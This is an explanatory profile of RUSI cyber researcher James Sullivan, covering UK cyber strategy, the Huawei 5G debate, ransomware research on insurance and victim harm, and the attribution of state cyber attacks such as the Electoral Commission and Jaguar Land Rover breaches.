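# James Sullivan on AI, cyber security and UK national security

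## Sullivan's career and early work on UK cyber strategy, to 2021

James Sullivan is the founder and director of the Cyber and Tech research group at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), an independent defence and security think tank in London. He writes and comments on how the British government should protect the country's computer systems from criminals and hostile states, and how much of that work private companies should do. He later began to address artificial intelligence too.

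According to his RUSI staff biography, *James Sullivan*, he worked as an intelligence analyst at the National Crime Agency, the UK body that pursues serious and organised crime, where he evaluated high-profile international cybercrime investigations. He then advised on threats and risk management in the cyber risk division of the professional services firm Deloitte before joining RUSI. The biography has no dates, but other publications give dates for some of his later titles. In 2019 he was a research fellow leading RUSI's cyber security programme. In January 2020, The Telegraph's *Huawei's restricted access to 5G network backed by top defence think tank* (2020) described him as head of cyber security research. By May 2021 he was director of cyber research, according to The Irish Times' *HSE cyberattackers tough to identify and even harder to catch* (2021).

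### RUSI and its route to government

The Duke of Wellington founded RUSI in 1831, according to RUSI's *Our Purpose*. It originally focused on military science, and today it is a charity that publishes research and holds events on defence and security. It has no formal power over policy, but it can present evidence and arguments to people who do. In cyber security, officials come to its workshops, its researchers give evidence to Parliament, and journalists quote them. For instance, after its cyber team studied the security of 5G mobile networks, it submitted evidence to the parliamentary Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, according to RUSI's project page *5G Cyber Security*.

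Former officials also publish through the institute. In *Organising a Government for Cyber*, Robert Hannigan (2019) described how the government built the National Cyber Security Centre. He ran GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, during that work. William Hague, a former foreign secretary who was then RUSI's chairman, wrote the foreword and commended the paper to policymakers in the UK and abroad.

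It is hard to establish from outside how much difference any of this makes. RUSI says its 2023 paper on UK-German defence cooperation helped to "crystallise the thinking" of the incoming Labour government, but a charity that depends on funders has an incentive to describe its influence generously, and ministers may well have been planning something similar already.

RUSI receives no core government funding, but it does take government contracts and grants. According to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*, these made up about £2.4 million of the £18.7 million it received in the year to March 2024, or roughly 13%. In 2019 the Foreign Office paid for one of Sullivan's early pieces, the RUSI event note *International Cyber Security Capacity Building Conference*. He wrote it with his colleague Sneha Dawda about a conference the department had held on helping other countries improve their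 cyber defences. Dawda and Sullivan suggested that such help could be a main objective of the next national cyber strategy, and that resources should match the ambition if ministers gave it higher priority. They also asked for measurable baselines so that officials could tell whether the programmes worked.

The group Sullivan built now runs four programmes, listed in RUSI's *Cyber and Tech* as strategy and statecraft, threats and resilience, disruptive technologies, and cloud computing for defence and national security. Its fellows include Hannigan and Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre. RUSI holds no corporate view and its researchers' opinions are their own, so a paper from the group is evidence of Sullivan's views only if he is a named author.

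### The threats and the public bodies

Much of his work concerns ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to lock a victim's systems or data and demand payment. When a ransomware gang attacked Ireland's health service in May 2021, Sullivan told The Irish Times that such groups work nine to five and employ team leaders, coders and money launderers.

State cyber operations are a separate problem. A government, or a group working for one, breaks into systems to steal secrets, cause disruption or interfere in another country's politics, and may not be seeking money. States use the term "offensive cyber" for their own operations to disrupt, damage or manipulate an adversary's systems or the people who rely on them.

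Three British bodies come up repeatedly in this field. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, advises organisations on cyber defence and helps them when an attack succeeds. It responded to more than 600 incidents in 2019 and more than 700 in 2020, according to the Cabinet Office's progress report *National Cyber Security Strategy 2016* (2020). The National Cyber Force (NCF) brings together defence and intelligence staff to carry out the UK's offensive cyber operations. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced AI models for the government. It did not yet exist in the years covered here.

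### The 2019 paper with Conrad Prince

Sullivan, a former crime analyst, made his first substantial contribution to the strategy debate in a 2019 briefing paper written with Conrad Prince. According to The Cipher Brief, a security news site that has published Prince, he was Director General for Operations and Deputy Director of GCHQ from 2008 to 2015, and was responsible for developing the national offensive cyber capability. He then became the government's Cyber Security Ambassador before joining RUSI. Prince's experience inside the system they were assessing gave the paper access and knowledge, but it also meant the paper was not a fully external audit.

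They assessed the National Cyber Security Strategy of 2016, which ministers had backed with £1.9 billion. In the launch announcement, *Britain's cyber security bolstered by world-class strategy* (2016), ministers promised to strengthen government's own defences, make sure industry protected critical national infrastructure (essential systems such as power and water) and use automated tools against common attacks. As evidence that automation worked, they said websites spreading one kind of malware now stayed up for less than two days, down from over a month.

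The government's approach changed as well as the budget. Under the previous strategy, from 2011, ministers had relied mainly on the market to raise standards, hoping that companies would see the risk and pay to reduce it. From 2016 the government did much more itself, above all by creating the NCSC.

Prince and Sullivan wrote at the halfway point, with a spending review approaching. They drew on a series of expert workshops with government, law enforcement, academics and companies. The fullest public summary of their findings is *RUSI Research on ‘The UK Cyber Strategy’* by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. techUK's members would bear part of the cost of any new rules, so some of the summary's emphasis is probably techUK's own.

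On that account the two authors counted the NCSC as a key success of the 2016 strategy, and thought it would make later initiatives easier to carry out if it had the resources. They judged that the UK was still a leading cyber nation with a strong international reputation. But progress on skills had been slow, and the government had acknowledged that it was raising security standards across the economy more slowly than planned, even though boards and newspapers were paying far more attention to attacks.

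In the paper, Prince and Sullivan, in *The UK Cyber Strategy*, put four questions to whoever would write the next strategy:

- What should the private sector and wider society do, and what would give them the incentive to do it?
- How should the UK handle the security problems of globalised technology, given that the argument over the Chinese supplier Huawei had narrowed attention to one company and one country?
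- Should cyber security become ordinary business for every department after 2021, or remain a centrally managed programme with its own protected money?
- What should the UK's international approach be after Brexit?

Most of the argument concerned the first of these. Prince and Sullivan wanted a "whole of society response", in which companies and citizens take on defined responsibilities alongside the state, with greater emphasis on the private sector. Two NCSC schemes were already steps in this direction, although both were at an early stage. Active Cyber Defence automatically blocks or removes common attacks at scale, so individual users have less to do, and Industry 100 brings company staff into the NCSC to work with officials.

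Voluntary schemes leave a gap, however. Organisations struggle to balance protection against cost, and a company that skimps on security may pass much of the damage on to its customers and suppliers. The authors suggested that regulation might be the answer. They pointed to lessons from two recent sets of rules with European origins: the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers personal data, and the Network and Information Systems Regulations, which put security duties on operators of essential services. Reporting the suggestion, techUK said that regulation "faces significant challenges" and that industry could not be expected to carry the strategy as government had. The authors also called for a broader debate about the effects of offensive cyber and how it fits with Britain's commitment to an open and secure internet.

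The National Audit Office (2019), which scrutinises public spending, examined how well the Cabinet Office was coordinating the programme. In June that year the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, whose findings Wired-Gov republished, concluded that the department could not justify how its approach was delivering value for money. The department had never drawn up a business case for the strategy as a whole. The MPs wanted a new long-term plan in place well before the strategy ended in March 2021. Prince and Sullivan were more positive than the MPs but agreed that planning needed to start early.

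### Huawei

In January 2020 the UK government was deciding whether to let Huawei supply equipment for 5G networks, and the United States was pressing for a complete ban. In a RUSI commentary, *Huawei, Not All the Way*, Sullivan backed the compromise that ministers were about to adopt, which kept Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the network but let it supply peripheral items such as masts and antennae.

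His case rests on the difference between a network's core and its edge. Core components route and switch traffic and have far more control over the network, whereas the failure of one antenna usually affects only a small area. If the two became indistinguishable, an intruder who entered at any point could in theory reach the rest of the network, and restricting a supplier to the edge would achieve little. Sullivan held that the functions remain distinct in 5G, and that engineers can contain the risk with resilient design, access controls, testing and monitoring. He added that a ban would do nothing about Russia, which had attacked successfully without supplying any of the equipment. He said confidence in Huawei was low, but noted that nobody had presented clear evidence of deliberate back doors in its products.

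He also argued that governments should be honest about their reasons for banning a supplier. A country might legitimately do so for political, economic or human rights reasons, but presenting a political choice as a technical one would "undermine the authority of our national technical experts". Sullivan developed the argument later in 2020 with Rebecca Lucas, a RUSI research analyst, in RUSI's *5G Cyber Security*. They recommended that states quickly identify the technologies in which they need more suppliers or a domestic source, and draw up an industrial strategy to fill the gaps.

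Sullivan and Prince agreed on much of this. Several sentences in the January commentary are almost identical to ones in *There's More to Cyber Than Huawei*, which Prince published alone with RUSI in 2019. One of them is about how little a product's national origin reveals about where its parts come from.

The compromise lasted less than six months. In July 2020 ministers ordered operators to remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027, after American sanctions disrupted the company's supply of chips and the NCSC revised its advice. The House of Commons Defence Committee then examined the removal in *The Security of 5G* (2020). According to FSMatters' *Defence Committee reports on 5G security*, the committee found clear evidence of collusion between Huawei and the Chinese state but was content that the company had been kept far enough from sensitive defence sites.

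None of this refutes Sullivan's technical claim about core and edge, and collusion with a government is a different allegation from back doors in equipment. But he was wrong to write that the decision should guide British policy on technology risk for the next decade and beyond. Although he had discussed Washington's threat to stop sharing intelligence, he had not considered that the US might damage Huawei's supply chain badly enough to change the technical assessment.

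### What the 2021 strategy took up

RUSI published three commentaries on the next strategy between 2020 and 2021, all written by Prince alone. They continue the questions of the joint paper, but the opinions are his. In *Five Principles for the Next UK Cyber Strategy* (2020), he argued for more robust regulation and a strategy that companies would feel was "done with them, not to them". In *What the Integrated Review Means for the UK's Cyber Strategy* (2021), he responded to the government's wider review of security and foreign policy. He was sceptical of its emphasis on the term "cyber power" and of the temptation to talk up offensive operations.

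The Cabinet Office published the government's new plan, *National Cyber Strategy 2022* (2021), on 15 December 2021. A whole-of-society response was now central to the plan. Support for that approach was the first objective under the first of five pillars, and a separate section set out roles and responsibilities across the UK. In RUSI's *The UK Government’s New Cyber Strategy*, Prince welcomed the plan for a National Cyber Advisory Board to bring government and civil society together.

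Another pillar covered globalised technology, with plans to strengthen British capacity in microprocessors, cryptography and the systems that run industrial equipment, close to what Sullivan and Lucas had recommended. A further pillar covered international leadership, and Prince found it far more purposeful than its equivalent in 2016. Ministers in effect chose both to make cyber security ordinary business and to keep a separate budget for it. They wanted it built into education, industrial and foreign policy, and they also paid for a large dedicated programme. Mönch's *Whole-of-Society Approach Underpinned by £2.6 Billion Budget* put the funding at £2.6 billion, contrary to the expectation in techUK's summary of the 2019 paper that the next strategy would have less money than the last.

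On regulation, Prince found references to new approaches for critical infrastructure but little detail, and the government did not introduce its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill until November 2025. In 2026, Sullivan's colleagues Jamie MacColl and Joseph Jarnecki were still calling for a more interventionist approach in RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*. Prince also doubted that the skills measures matched the size of the shortage.

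The 2021 strategy matches the 2019 paper fairly well on themes but rather less well on how to enforce them. The similarity is weak evidence that ministers got the themes from RUSI, because officials had taken part in the workshops behind the paper and some of the ideas may have originated in Whitehall.

There was less overlap on crime. Prince described a global ransomware epidemic that was halting businesses and public services, and saw no sign in the government's plans of a radically new way to tackle it. Sullivan had begun publishing on ransomware by then.

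## Ransomware research and the harm to victims, 2021 to 2025

Sullivan's first paper on ransomware, *Ransomware: A Perfect Storm*, came out in March 2021, nine months before the government's new cyber strategy. He wrote it with James Muir, who led threat research at BAE Systems Applied Intelligence, the defence company's cyber security arm. The paper used BAE's records to describe how the gangs worked, then listed options for governments. Sullivan later co-wrote further ransomware papers, with colleagues as lead authors, that shifted the focus from the criminals to the victims.

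### Double extortion

BAE Systems' *Ransomware Report calls for urgent action after surge in attacks* (2021) records more than 1,200 attacks in 2020 in which criminals stole a victim's data and then named the victim on a blog. The attackers used 16 strains of ransomware and hit 63 countries. About 60% of the victims were American or had their headquarters in the US. None were in Russia, where BAE's researchers believed most of the gangs were based, or in many other post-Soviet countries. The Economist's explanation, which appears in RUSI's *Ransomware highlights the challenges and subtleties of cyber security* (2021), was that criminals target America for its money and avoid offending close to home.

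The number of victims named on the blogs rose by 200% between June and October 2020. Some of that increase may have come from more gangs starting blogs, and the count leaves out victims who paid before the gangs named them. BAE also sells protection against these attacks. The figures are good evidence that a new tactic was spreading fast, but weaker evidence of the total number of attacks.

The tactic is called double extortion. MacColl, Hüsch and colleagues (2024), in *The Scourge of Ransomware*, dated it to late 2019. A typical attack goes like this:

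1. The attackers get into a network. They may exploit a software flaw or badly secured remote access, trick an employee with a phishing email, or buy a way in from a specialist broker.
2. They spread through the network, looking for the backups and for an administrator account that controls thousands of computers.
3. They copy out sensitive data. Accounts and insurance policies are useful to them because they show what the victim can afford.
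4. They encrypt the files, often at a weekend or on a public holiday, and leave a ransom note.
5. They threaten to publish the stolen data if the victim refuses to pay. Some also contact journalists, or the victim's staff and customers.

Before ransomware gangs began stealing data as well as encrypting it, an organisation with good offline backups could restore its systems and ignore the ransom demand. Backups don't stop criminals from selling stolen data, and some gangs have since stopped encrypting files and rely on theft alone.

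The "perfect storm" was a set of conditions that made ransomware profitable. Victims often paid, and Russian police left the gangs alone. Many organisations found their systems difficult and expensive to secure, and the pandemic may have made this worse by sending staff home to work over remote connections.

Sullivan and Muir grouped their policy options under prevent, pursue, protect and prepare, four headings that already guided work on cybercrime. The options included a law against paying ransoms and action on penetration testing tools, which security professionals use to probe a client's defences and criminals use to break in. They also suggested national and international arrangements to help organisations prepare. They accepted that payment might be a last resort for some victims, but argued that every payment keeps the ransomware business going. In the announcement, Sullivan said "the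 current model to tackle ransomware is ineffective" and told policymakers to "get a grip".

The paper proposed a ban on ransom payments as an option for debate but did not recommend it outright. It called for more research first on several complications, including the role of insurers.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers some of the costs of an attack, and some policies reimburse the ransom. Critics accuse insurers of funding organised crime. They argue that insurers are too ready to reimburse ransoms because a ransom is often cheaper than rebuilding a client's systems, and that this pushes ransoms up and encourages more attacks. They also suspect that gangs look for insured victims because they expect them to pay more.

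MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues (2023) examined these claims through a year of interviews and workshops for *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*. Sullivan was the second of seven authors, who came from RUSI and three universities, and the NCSC was one of the two funders. The team found "no compelling evidence" that victims with insurance are much more likely to pay than those without it. They also thought critics had overstated the deliberate targeting of insured companies. But they found that criminals who come across a policy during an attack use it as leverage and demand more.

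That last finding matters because a gang's income depends on how much victims pay as well as how many of them pay. Insurance could therefore increase that income by raising ransoms, even if it made nobody more willing to pay. Interviews cannot establish the size of either effect. Measuring them would require claims data on insured and uninsured victims of similar size, and the authors said reliable data were hard to collect. They also consulted underwriters, incident responders and negotiators, some of whom have a commercial interest in the findings.

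MacColl and colleagues wanted "ransom discipline", meaning that fewer victims pay and the rest pay less. They did not want to ban payments or stop insurers from covering them. Insurers have some influence because they choose the response firms their clients call in, and the researchers recommended choosing firms with a record of resolving attacks without payment. They also wanted insurers to agree on minimum conditions for payment, requiring clients to exhaust the alternatives, check for sanctions and notify the authorities first. They partly blamed the government, whose "black-and-white position" on ransoms had left victims without advice on how to negotiate.

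Insurers can also demand better security before they offer cover. In June 2021, a RUSI paper by MacColl, Sullivan and Jason Nurse of the University of Kent found that much of this potential was unfulfilled. By 2023, after several years of heavy losses, insurers had begun to make such demands. The 2023 paper still regarded insurance as no substitute for regulation, partly because few organisations buy it, and called the government's light-touch approach unsustainable. This was a firmer position on regulation than Sullivan and Prince had taken in 2019.

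### The 2024 interviews

The two 2024 papers came from one project by RUSI and the University of Kent, funded by the NCSC and the Research Institute for Sociotechnical Cyber Security. Between November 2022 and March 2023 the researchers interviewed 42 people. Twenty worked for victim organisations, including four in education, three technology companies, two councils and two government agencies. The other 22 dealt with attacks professionally, as incident responders (specialists who investigate a breach and help restore systems), lawyers, insurance staff, negotiators, police officers or NCSC officials. The team also held two workshops to gather evidence and check its findings.

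Sullivan was the fourth of seven authors on the January paper, *The Scourge of Ransomware*. The July paper, *‘Your Data is Stolen and Encrypted’* (Hüsch, Mott and colleagues, 2024), lists him as one of four contributors after the three main authors. Neither paper seems to be mainly his work.

In January, MacColl and colleagues sorted the harm into three orders. First-order harm falls on the attacked organisation and its staff. Second-order harm falls on people and organisations that depend on it, such as patients, customers and suppliers. Third-order harm is the cumulative effect of many attacks on the economy, national security and society.

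Victims' direct losses went well beyond the ransom. One victim in education lost the use of more than 10,000 computers. Teachers at an academy trust permanently lost their teaching materials, in some cases 20 years' worth. A charity had to delay £3 million of membership renewals by a month. Lawyers and incident responders often cost more than the ransom demand. Victims worried a great deal about their reputations, but several found clients sympathetic. One professional services firm thought it had lost more standing with its staff than with its customers.

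The researchers considered psychological harm to staff the most neglected part of the problem. Interviewees described panic, guilt, shame and fear for their jobs. One engineering company brought in a post-traumatic stress support team. IT workers suffered most because they understood how serious the situation was and felt responsible for it. One outside responder called them "the main victims of crime here". A business owner said the attack had brought them close to suicide.

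Lack of sleep was the most common physical effect, and people also lost weight or became dehydrated. One interviewee reported a heart attack that required surgery, with the stress of managing the incident as a key factor. A law enforcement interviewee knew of an IT worker who took their own life after an attack. The researchers described the most serious cases as exceptions. Some of these people had existing health conditions, and an interview cannot establish how much the attack contributed.

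The clearest examples of second-order harm are in health care and local government. The 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, on which Sullivan commented at the time, disrupted cancer treatment for 513 patients and stopped radiotherapy at five centres. After criminals attacked Hackney Council in London in October 2020, a disabled resident went without social care for months and told a journalist that she could not wash herself. People who already rely on public services tend to suffer most from such attacks.

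The research also found that encryption does more harm to these people than data theft does. Criminals were not systematically using stolen personal records for fraud, because extortion paid better. A negotiator valued one person's record at $1 to $4, and sorting a stolen dataset took lawyers and forensic experts weeks or months. If that is right, a victim who pays only to keep data private may be getting little for the money. But the interviews ended in March 2023, and the finding depends on sorting being slow and expensive, while AI is making it faster and cheaper.

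Third-order harm is the hardest to measure. The authors listed broken supply chains, lost output, declining trust in the state and an advantage for Russia, which shelters gangs and sometimes gives them tasks. An official from a developing country described fruit rotting at the docks after an attack disabled the country's customs system. Nobody can reliably estimate the cost to Britain. The National Crime Agency estimated that fewer than 10% of victims report attacks to Action Fraud, the national reporting centre, and many victims never add up their own long-term losses. The authors found little evidence that ransomware had reduced the British public's trust in the NCSC or the police.

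### What made attacks worse or better

In July Hüsch and colleagues used the same interviews to ask why some victims fared better than others. Timing was one factor, and it was partly luck. Several organisations had just paid their staff when the attack came, while others were already exhausted by the pandemic. Large companies usually had money and specialists on call. For a very small firm, an attack could threaten the owner's home, and one owner said that only insurance had protected theirs.

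Preparation helped if it was specific to a cyber attack. Many organisations had emergency plans for a fire or flood, which assumed that email and invoicing would still work. Interviewees advised keeping a printed plan and deciding beforehand which systems to restore first. One engineering company had hired extra staff because of an exercise it ran a few months before the attack, and it described those staff as critical to its response.

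Management mattered about as much as technology. Staff coped better when leaders made decisions early, divided up the work and made people rest, and worse when managers looked for someone to blame. At one charity, poor sleep, poor food and too much caffeine during the response led to a hospital visit.

Victims had mixed experiences of outside help. Most insured victims praised their insurers for assembling a team quickly. Lawyers protected organisations from later claims but often stopped staff from sharing information, and one victim felt guilty after criminals attacked an acquaintance, because a warning might have prevented it. One incident responder said that in about half of his firm's recent ransomware cases the victim had already tried another company. Victims expected little technical help from the police and resented unreturned calls. They thought better of the NCSC, although many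 did not know when it would step in. The NCSC funded the research, so that comparison deserves some caution, but the authors did criticise the confusion about its role.

Hüsch and colleagues wanted victim support to focus on psychological harm, through counselling, compensation or time off. This differed considerably from the usual advice on backups and passwords.

A sample like this can show what kinds of harm occur and how one leads to another, but not how common they are. The victims were volunteers, more came from the public sector than the private, and very few ran small businesses. People who had paid a ransom may have been less willing to talk. The researchers interviewed no patients, residents or customers, so most of the evidence on second-order harm comes from news reports, other studies and professionals. They also interviewed nobody whose organisation had closed because of an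 attack.

### Marks & Spencer

The three orders of harm are easier to judge when applied to a case that the research did not cover. Criminals attacked the retailer Marks & Spencer with ransomware over the Easter weekend of 2025. According to Raconteur, a business magazine, the company suspended all online orders and could not take contactless payments in its shops. More than two months later it had restored only some of its online services.

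Those are first-order harms, and so is the financial loss. In May 2025 M&S told investors to expect a reduction of about £300 million in that year's operating profit, before insurance and cost savings. Raconteur gives the £300 million as a fall in market value, which is a different measure and probably a mistake. Its account covers the money and the disrupted services but not the staff who had to rebuild the systems. MacColl and colleagues had found the same gap in earlier coverage.

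The second-order harm fell on shoppers who could not place orders and on customers whose information the attackers obtained. M&S said this information did not include passwords or payment details. Judging by the 2024 interviews, most of these customers were more likely to experience worry than fraud. Suppliers probably lost orders too.

Third-order harm is harder to find in an attack on a single retailer, because most shoppers could go elsewhere. Adding M&S's whole loss to a national total would overstate the damage, since some of its lost sales went to competitors. The case for national harm rests on the series of attacks. Within ten days, criminals also attacked Harrods and the Co-op, leaving empty shelves in many Co-op shops. In September, an attack halted production at Jaguar Land Rover.

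### Banning ransom payments

In January 2025 the Home Office proposed to ban ransom payments by public bodies, including councils, schools and the NHS, and by operators of critical national infrastructure. It wanted to make essential services less attractive to criminals by removing the prospect of payment. Other victims would have to tell the authorities before they paid. In 2023 MacColl and colleagues had wanted insurers to impose a similar requirement.

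The main objection to a ban on ransom payments is that it could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Three of the victim organisations in the 2024 interviews had clearly gained from paying. Students at a European educational institution were able to sit their exams as usual, a technology company stayed in business, and an outsourcing firm had so far kept its stolen data off the internet. Under a ban, a hospital or council without usable backups would lose the option to pay, and its patients or residents would suffer much of the harm. Many organisations are not ready for a ban, and *Ransomware: The Final Frontier*, a RUSI commentary on the government's plans, describes response plans that are often outdated, incomplete or ignored.

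Paying a ransom is an unreliable remedy. One negotiator told Hüsch and colleagues that every gang eventually "goes rogue", by demanding more money, supplying keys that do not work or releasing the data anyway. A ransomware specialist said that victims who agonised over whether to pay prolonged the worst phase of the crisis, while those who ruled it out early could concentrate on rebuilding. A ban on payments would at least make that decision for victims before an attack.

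It is less clear that a ban would deter attacks. Most gangs take whatever access they can get, and may not check whether a victim is allowed to pay until they have broken in. Hüsch and colleagues suspected, from the low number of payers in their sample, that public bodies already pay less often. If so, a ban would remove little of the gangs' income. Criminals who did respond to the ban might turn to private companies such as M&S, which it would not cover.

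Sullivan's co-written work does not clearly support or oppose a ban on ransom payments. He and Muir offered a ban as an option in 2021. The 2023 paper did not advocate an outright ban, but the government's version is narrower. The evidence he helped to gather suggests that a ban would be much safer if ministers first paid for backups and recovery support in the organisations it covers.

In July 2025 the Home Office said it would go ahead with the ban, after nearly three-quarters of respondents to its consultation supported it. The ban requires legislation, but the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that ministers introduced did not include it.

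## State attacks and Britain's offensive cyber operations, 2023 to 2026

Unlike ransomware gangs, which announce themselves because they want money, spies try to stay hidden. Attribution, the work of identifying who was behind a breach, therefore relies on technical traces and the choice of target. Sullivan has usually commented on attribution within a day or two of a breach becoming public, when little evidence was available.

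### The Electoral Commission and the armed forces

On 8 August 2023 the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, disclosed that hackers had first entered its systems in August 2021 and that it had not noticed them until October 2022. They had access to copies of the electoral registers, which held the name and address of anyone registered to vote in the UK between 2014 and 2022, except people who had registered anonymously. Each year's register covered about 40 million people, although some of the entries were already public.

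Sullivan's fullest comments on the Electoral Commission hack are in McGrath's *Russia among ‘usual suspects’ after elections watchdog hack, expert suggests* (2023). He said naming a culprit was speculation at that stage, but it was difficult to ignore the "usual suspects" of Russia and China. He leaned slightly towards China, which he said was willing to sit in a network for long periods, whereas Russia did "all sorts" of things. He thought it was too early to blame Moscow, according to RUSI's *Electoral roll cyber attack could have been work of China* (2023), an extract from The Telegraph. He was more confident about the motive, and told the i newspaper that the hack looked like a major espionage operation, according to RUSI's *Electoral Commission cyber attack could be part of ‘major espionage operation’* (2023).

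He inferred espionage from three things: the kind of data, the lack of any known financial impact, and the 14 months the intruders had spent in the network. None is conclusive. The lack of a ransom demand makes an ordinary extortion gang unlikely, but a thief might have sold the data quietly or failed to find a buyer. A long stay is also weaker evidence than it once was. In December 2024 Sullivan recommended a RUSI commentary by Selena Larson on Bluesky and repeated its argument that professional criminal groups are now as persistent as state hackers. Together, the three signs still made espionage the best guess, since a list of voters' addresses is worth little to an extortionist.

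*UK holds China state-affiliated organisations and individuals responsible for malicious cyber activity*, published by the UK government in March 2024, reported the NCSC's assessment that a Chinese state-affiliated entity was "highly likely" to have compromised the Electoral Commission. British intelligence analysts use that phrase to mean a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. China's embassy in London called the accusation slander.

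Sullivan's reading therefore matched the government's on the motive and one of his two suspects. The NCSC did not publish its evidence, so the match does not prove him right. He had also told the i that the intruders were looking for ways into other networks, which the government's statement did not mention.

On the same day, ministers sanctioned a front company and two members of APT31, a Chinese hacking group, for a separate campaign against parliamentarians. They did not accuse any of the three of the Electoral Commission breach. In RUSI's *Western governments struggle to coordinate response to Chinese hacking* (2024), Sullivan's colleague Jamie MacColl said the government had "conflated two separate issues" in a way that would confuse the public.

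Sullivan said much less about the armed forces breach of May 2024. Intruders had reached a contractor-run payroll system that held the names and bank details of serving and former personnel. News reports blamed China. The defence secretary, Grant Shapps, told MPs that he could not rule out state involvement, but he did not name a country. He said investigators had not found evidence that anyone had removed the data. In RUSI's *China accused of hacking UK’s armed forces in huge cyberattack* (2024), Sullivan did not repeat the accusation against China, but said that any compromise of data in such an organisation was serious by nature. That is reasonable, but too general to test against later events.

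### China, Huawei and attacks on infrastructure

By the end of 2024 Sullivan was more worried about China, and not only about spying. A Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine US telecommunications providers, which let it locate millions of Americans and record phone calls. Sullivan posted that "just focusing on Huawei" had not fully dealt with the weaknesses of older telecoms networks. His post was consistent with his 2020 argument that a hostile state can attack a network without having supplied any of its equipment, and the case supports that argument well. It doesn't show that removing Huawei was a mistake, because a network can be at risk from both its supplier and its old equipment.

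In March 2025 Sullivan promoted *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, a RUSI commentary by Ciaran Martin, and described a "profound change in China as a cyber threat actor". Martin argued that China had moved from stealing information to preparing for disruptive attacks on Western critical infrastructure, and Sullivan's post endorsed that analysis. That October Sullivan discussed the scale of cyber attacks, and what governments could do about them, on the broadcaster Gavin Esler's podcast *This Is Not a Drill*.

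In RUSI's Annual Security Lecture on 17 June 2026, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said that in the year to May the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations that support it. He said the agency believed about 75% of them were linked to states (RUSI, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, 2026).

The headline is broader than the figure, because Horne was counting incidents that the NCSC had handled, and the agency concentrates on serious cases. Two months earlier, he had said that criminal threats such as ransomware were still the most common risk to organisations, as Tabahriti (2026) reported for Reuters. He also said then that most of the gravest incidents came "directly or indirectly" from states. "Indirectly" could include attacks by criminals whom a government merely protects.

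### Jaguar Land Rover

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover shows how hard it can be to separate crime from state action. On 31 August 2025 hackers launched ransomware inside the carmaker's network. Within hours the company shut down its systems to stop them from taking complete control, which halted factories in England, Brazil, China, India and Slovakia. Production stopped for five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), which grades the economic severity of cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion, within a modelled range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Most of the cost was lost output at the company and its suppliers. MacColl sits on the centre's technical committee.

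A loose collective calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility for the JLR cyber attack on the messaging service Telegram, and many news outlets believed the claim. In October 2025 The Telegraph reported that investigators were considering whether Russia was involved. Officials cautioned against speculation, according to Cyber Daily's *Russia considered a suspect in JLR cyber attack investigation*.

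The main evidence for Russian involvement comes from a New York Times investigation of 26 June 2026, which Malaysia's The Star republished in full as *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026). Five anonymous people familiar with the inquiry told the newspaper that a group of Russian hackers was responsible. Microsoft had been tracking the group and alerted the targeted company within days. The attackers had exploited flaws in ageing technology, whereas the collective usually tricked staff into giving it access. Some of the specialists had not seen the attackers' encryption before. The investigation did not establish whether the Kremlin had ordered the attack or tolerated it. The Kremlin's spokesman said Russia knew nothing about the attack.

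Many later articles, including The Star's *Inside the US$2.5bil cyberattack that shut down Jaguar Land Rover* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Cyber-Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*, rest on this one investigation and do not independently confirm it. Al Carns, a former defence minister, went further in July and told a Chatham House event that a state had sponsored the attack. The Telegraph made his remarks public in October. According to Pressorg24's *Россию подозревают в масштабной кибератаке на Jaguar Land Rover*, a Ukrainian summary of that story, Carns said he was not relying on an official Ministry of Defence assessment, but thought an attack of this size was unlikely to have escaped the notice of the state whose territory the hackers used. The government had still not named anyone.

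Those who suspect the Russian state point mainly to the lack of a ransom demand. *What's in a Norm?* (Leiserson, 2026) argued that criminals would have used the publicity to press the company for money, while saboteurs had no need to. Paul Reynolds, a security architect, made the same point in Page's *JLR hack attribution turns spotlight on Britain's offensive cyber capability* (2026). But the New York Times reported that the attackers had told the company not to contact the British authorities and had promised to be in touch within 72 hours. Extortion attempts often start this way. The company called in the authorities anyway and eventually forced the hackers out, which may have cut the attempt short.

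The same problem affects the reasoning Sullivan used in 2023. The Russian hackers were in the network by June 2025 and waited at least two months, and no demand for money followed. Those signs would again have suggested a state, and perhaps spying, but the attack paralysed a manufacturer. Patience and a lack of financial motive can't show who gave the order, though they are useful clues for a first comment to a journalist.

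The Russian state may not have given an order. Russian intelligence has used criminals before. Britain sanctioned Evil Corp, a Moscow ransomware group, in 2024, and the National Crime Agency said Russian intelligence services had used the group for attacks and espionage against NATO allies. Kaveh Ranjbar, who runs a security company, told Page that it is often better to ask whether the Russian state "created the conditions" by leaving criminals alone.

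The distinction affects how Britain can respond. It can sanction a gang using evidence about the gang, but to accuse the Kremlin publicly it needs evidence that the Kremlin ordered the attack or knew about it. Leiserson thought Russian hackers were very likely responsible but was less sure of their link to the government. He argued that Russia was at fault either way, because UN members have agreed not to knowingly let others use their territory for such attacks. He also thought British silence would encourage more attacks, because Russia would conclude that Britain either could not identify the culprits or would not act.

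That is a good reason for ministers to publish what they know, but a weaker reason to publish before they are sure, because a mistaken accusation would make later ones less credible.

### The National Cyber Force's doctrine

Public blame is only one possible response. Britain has also carried out secret intrusions and sabotage against Russia, according to former British and American intelligence officials who spoke to the New York Times. The government has never confirmed this. Such work would normally fall to the National Cyber Force, whose *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) describes its general approach.

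The NCF set itself three principles. Its operations should be accountable, meaning legal and ethical; precise in their timing and targets; and calibrated, meaning that planners assess the likely impact, including the risk of escalation. The foreign and defence secretaries are jointly responsible for the force.

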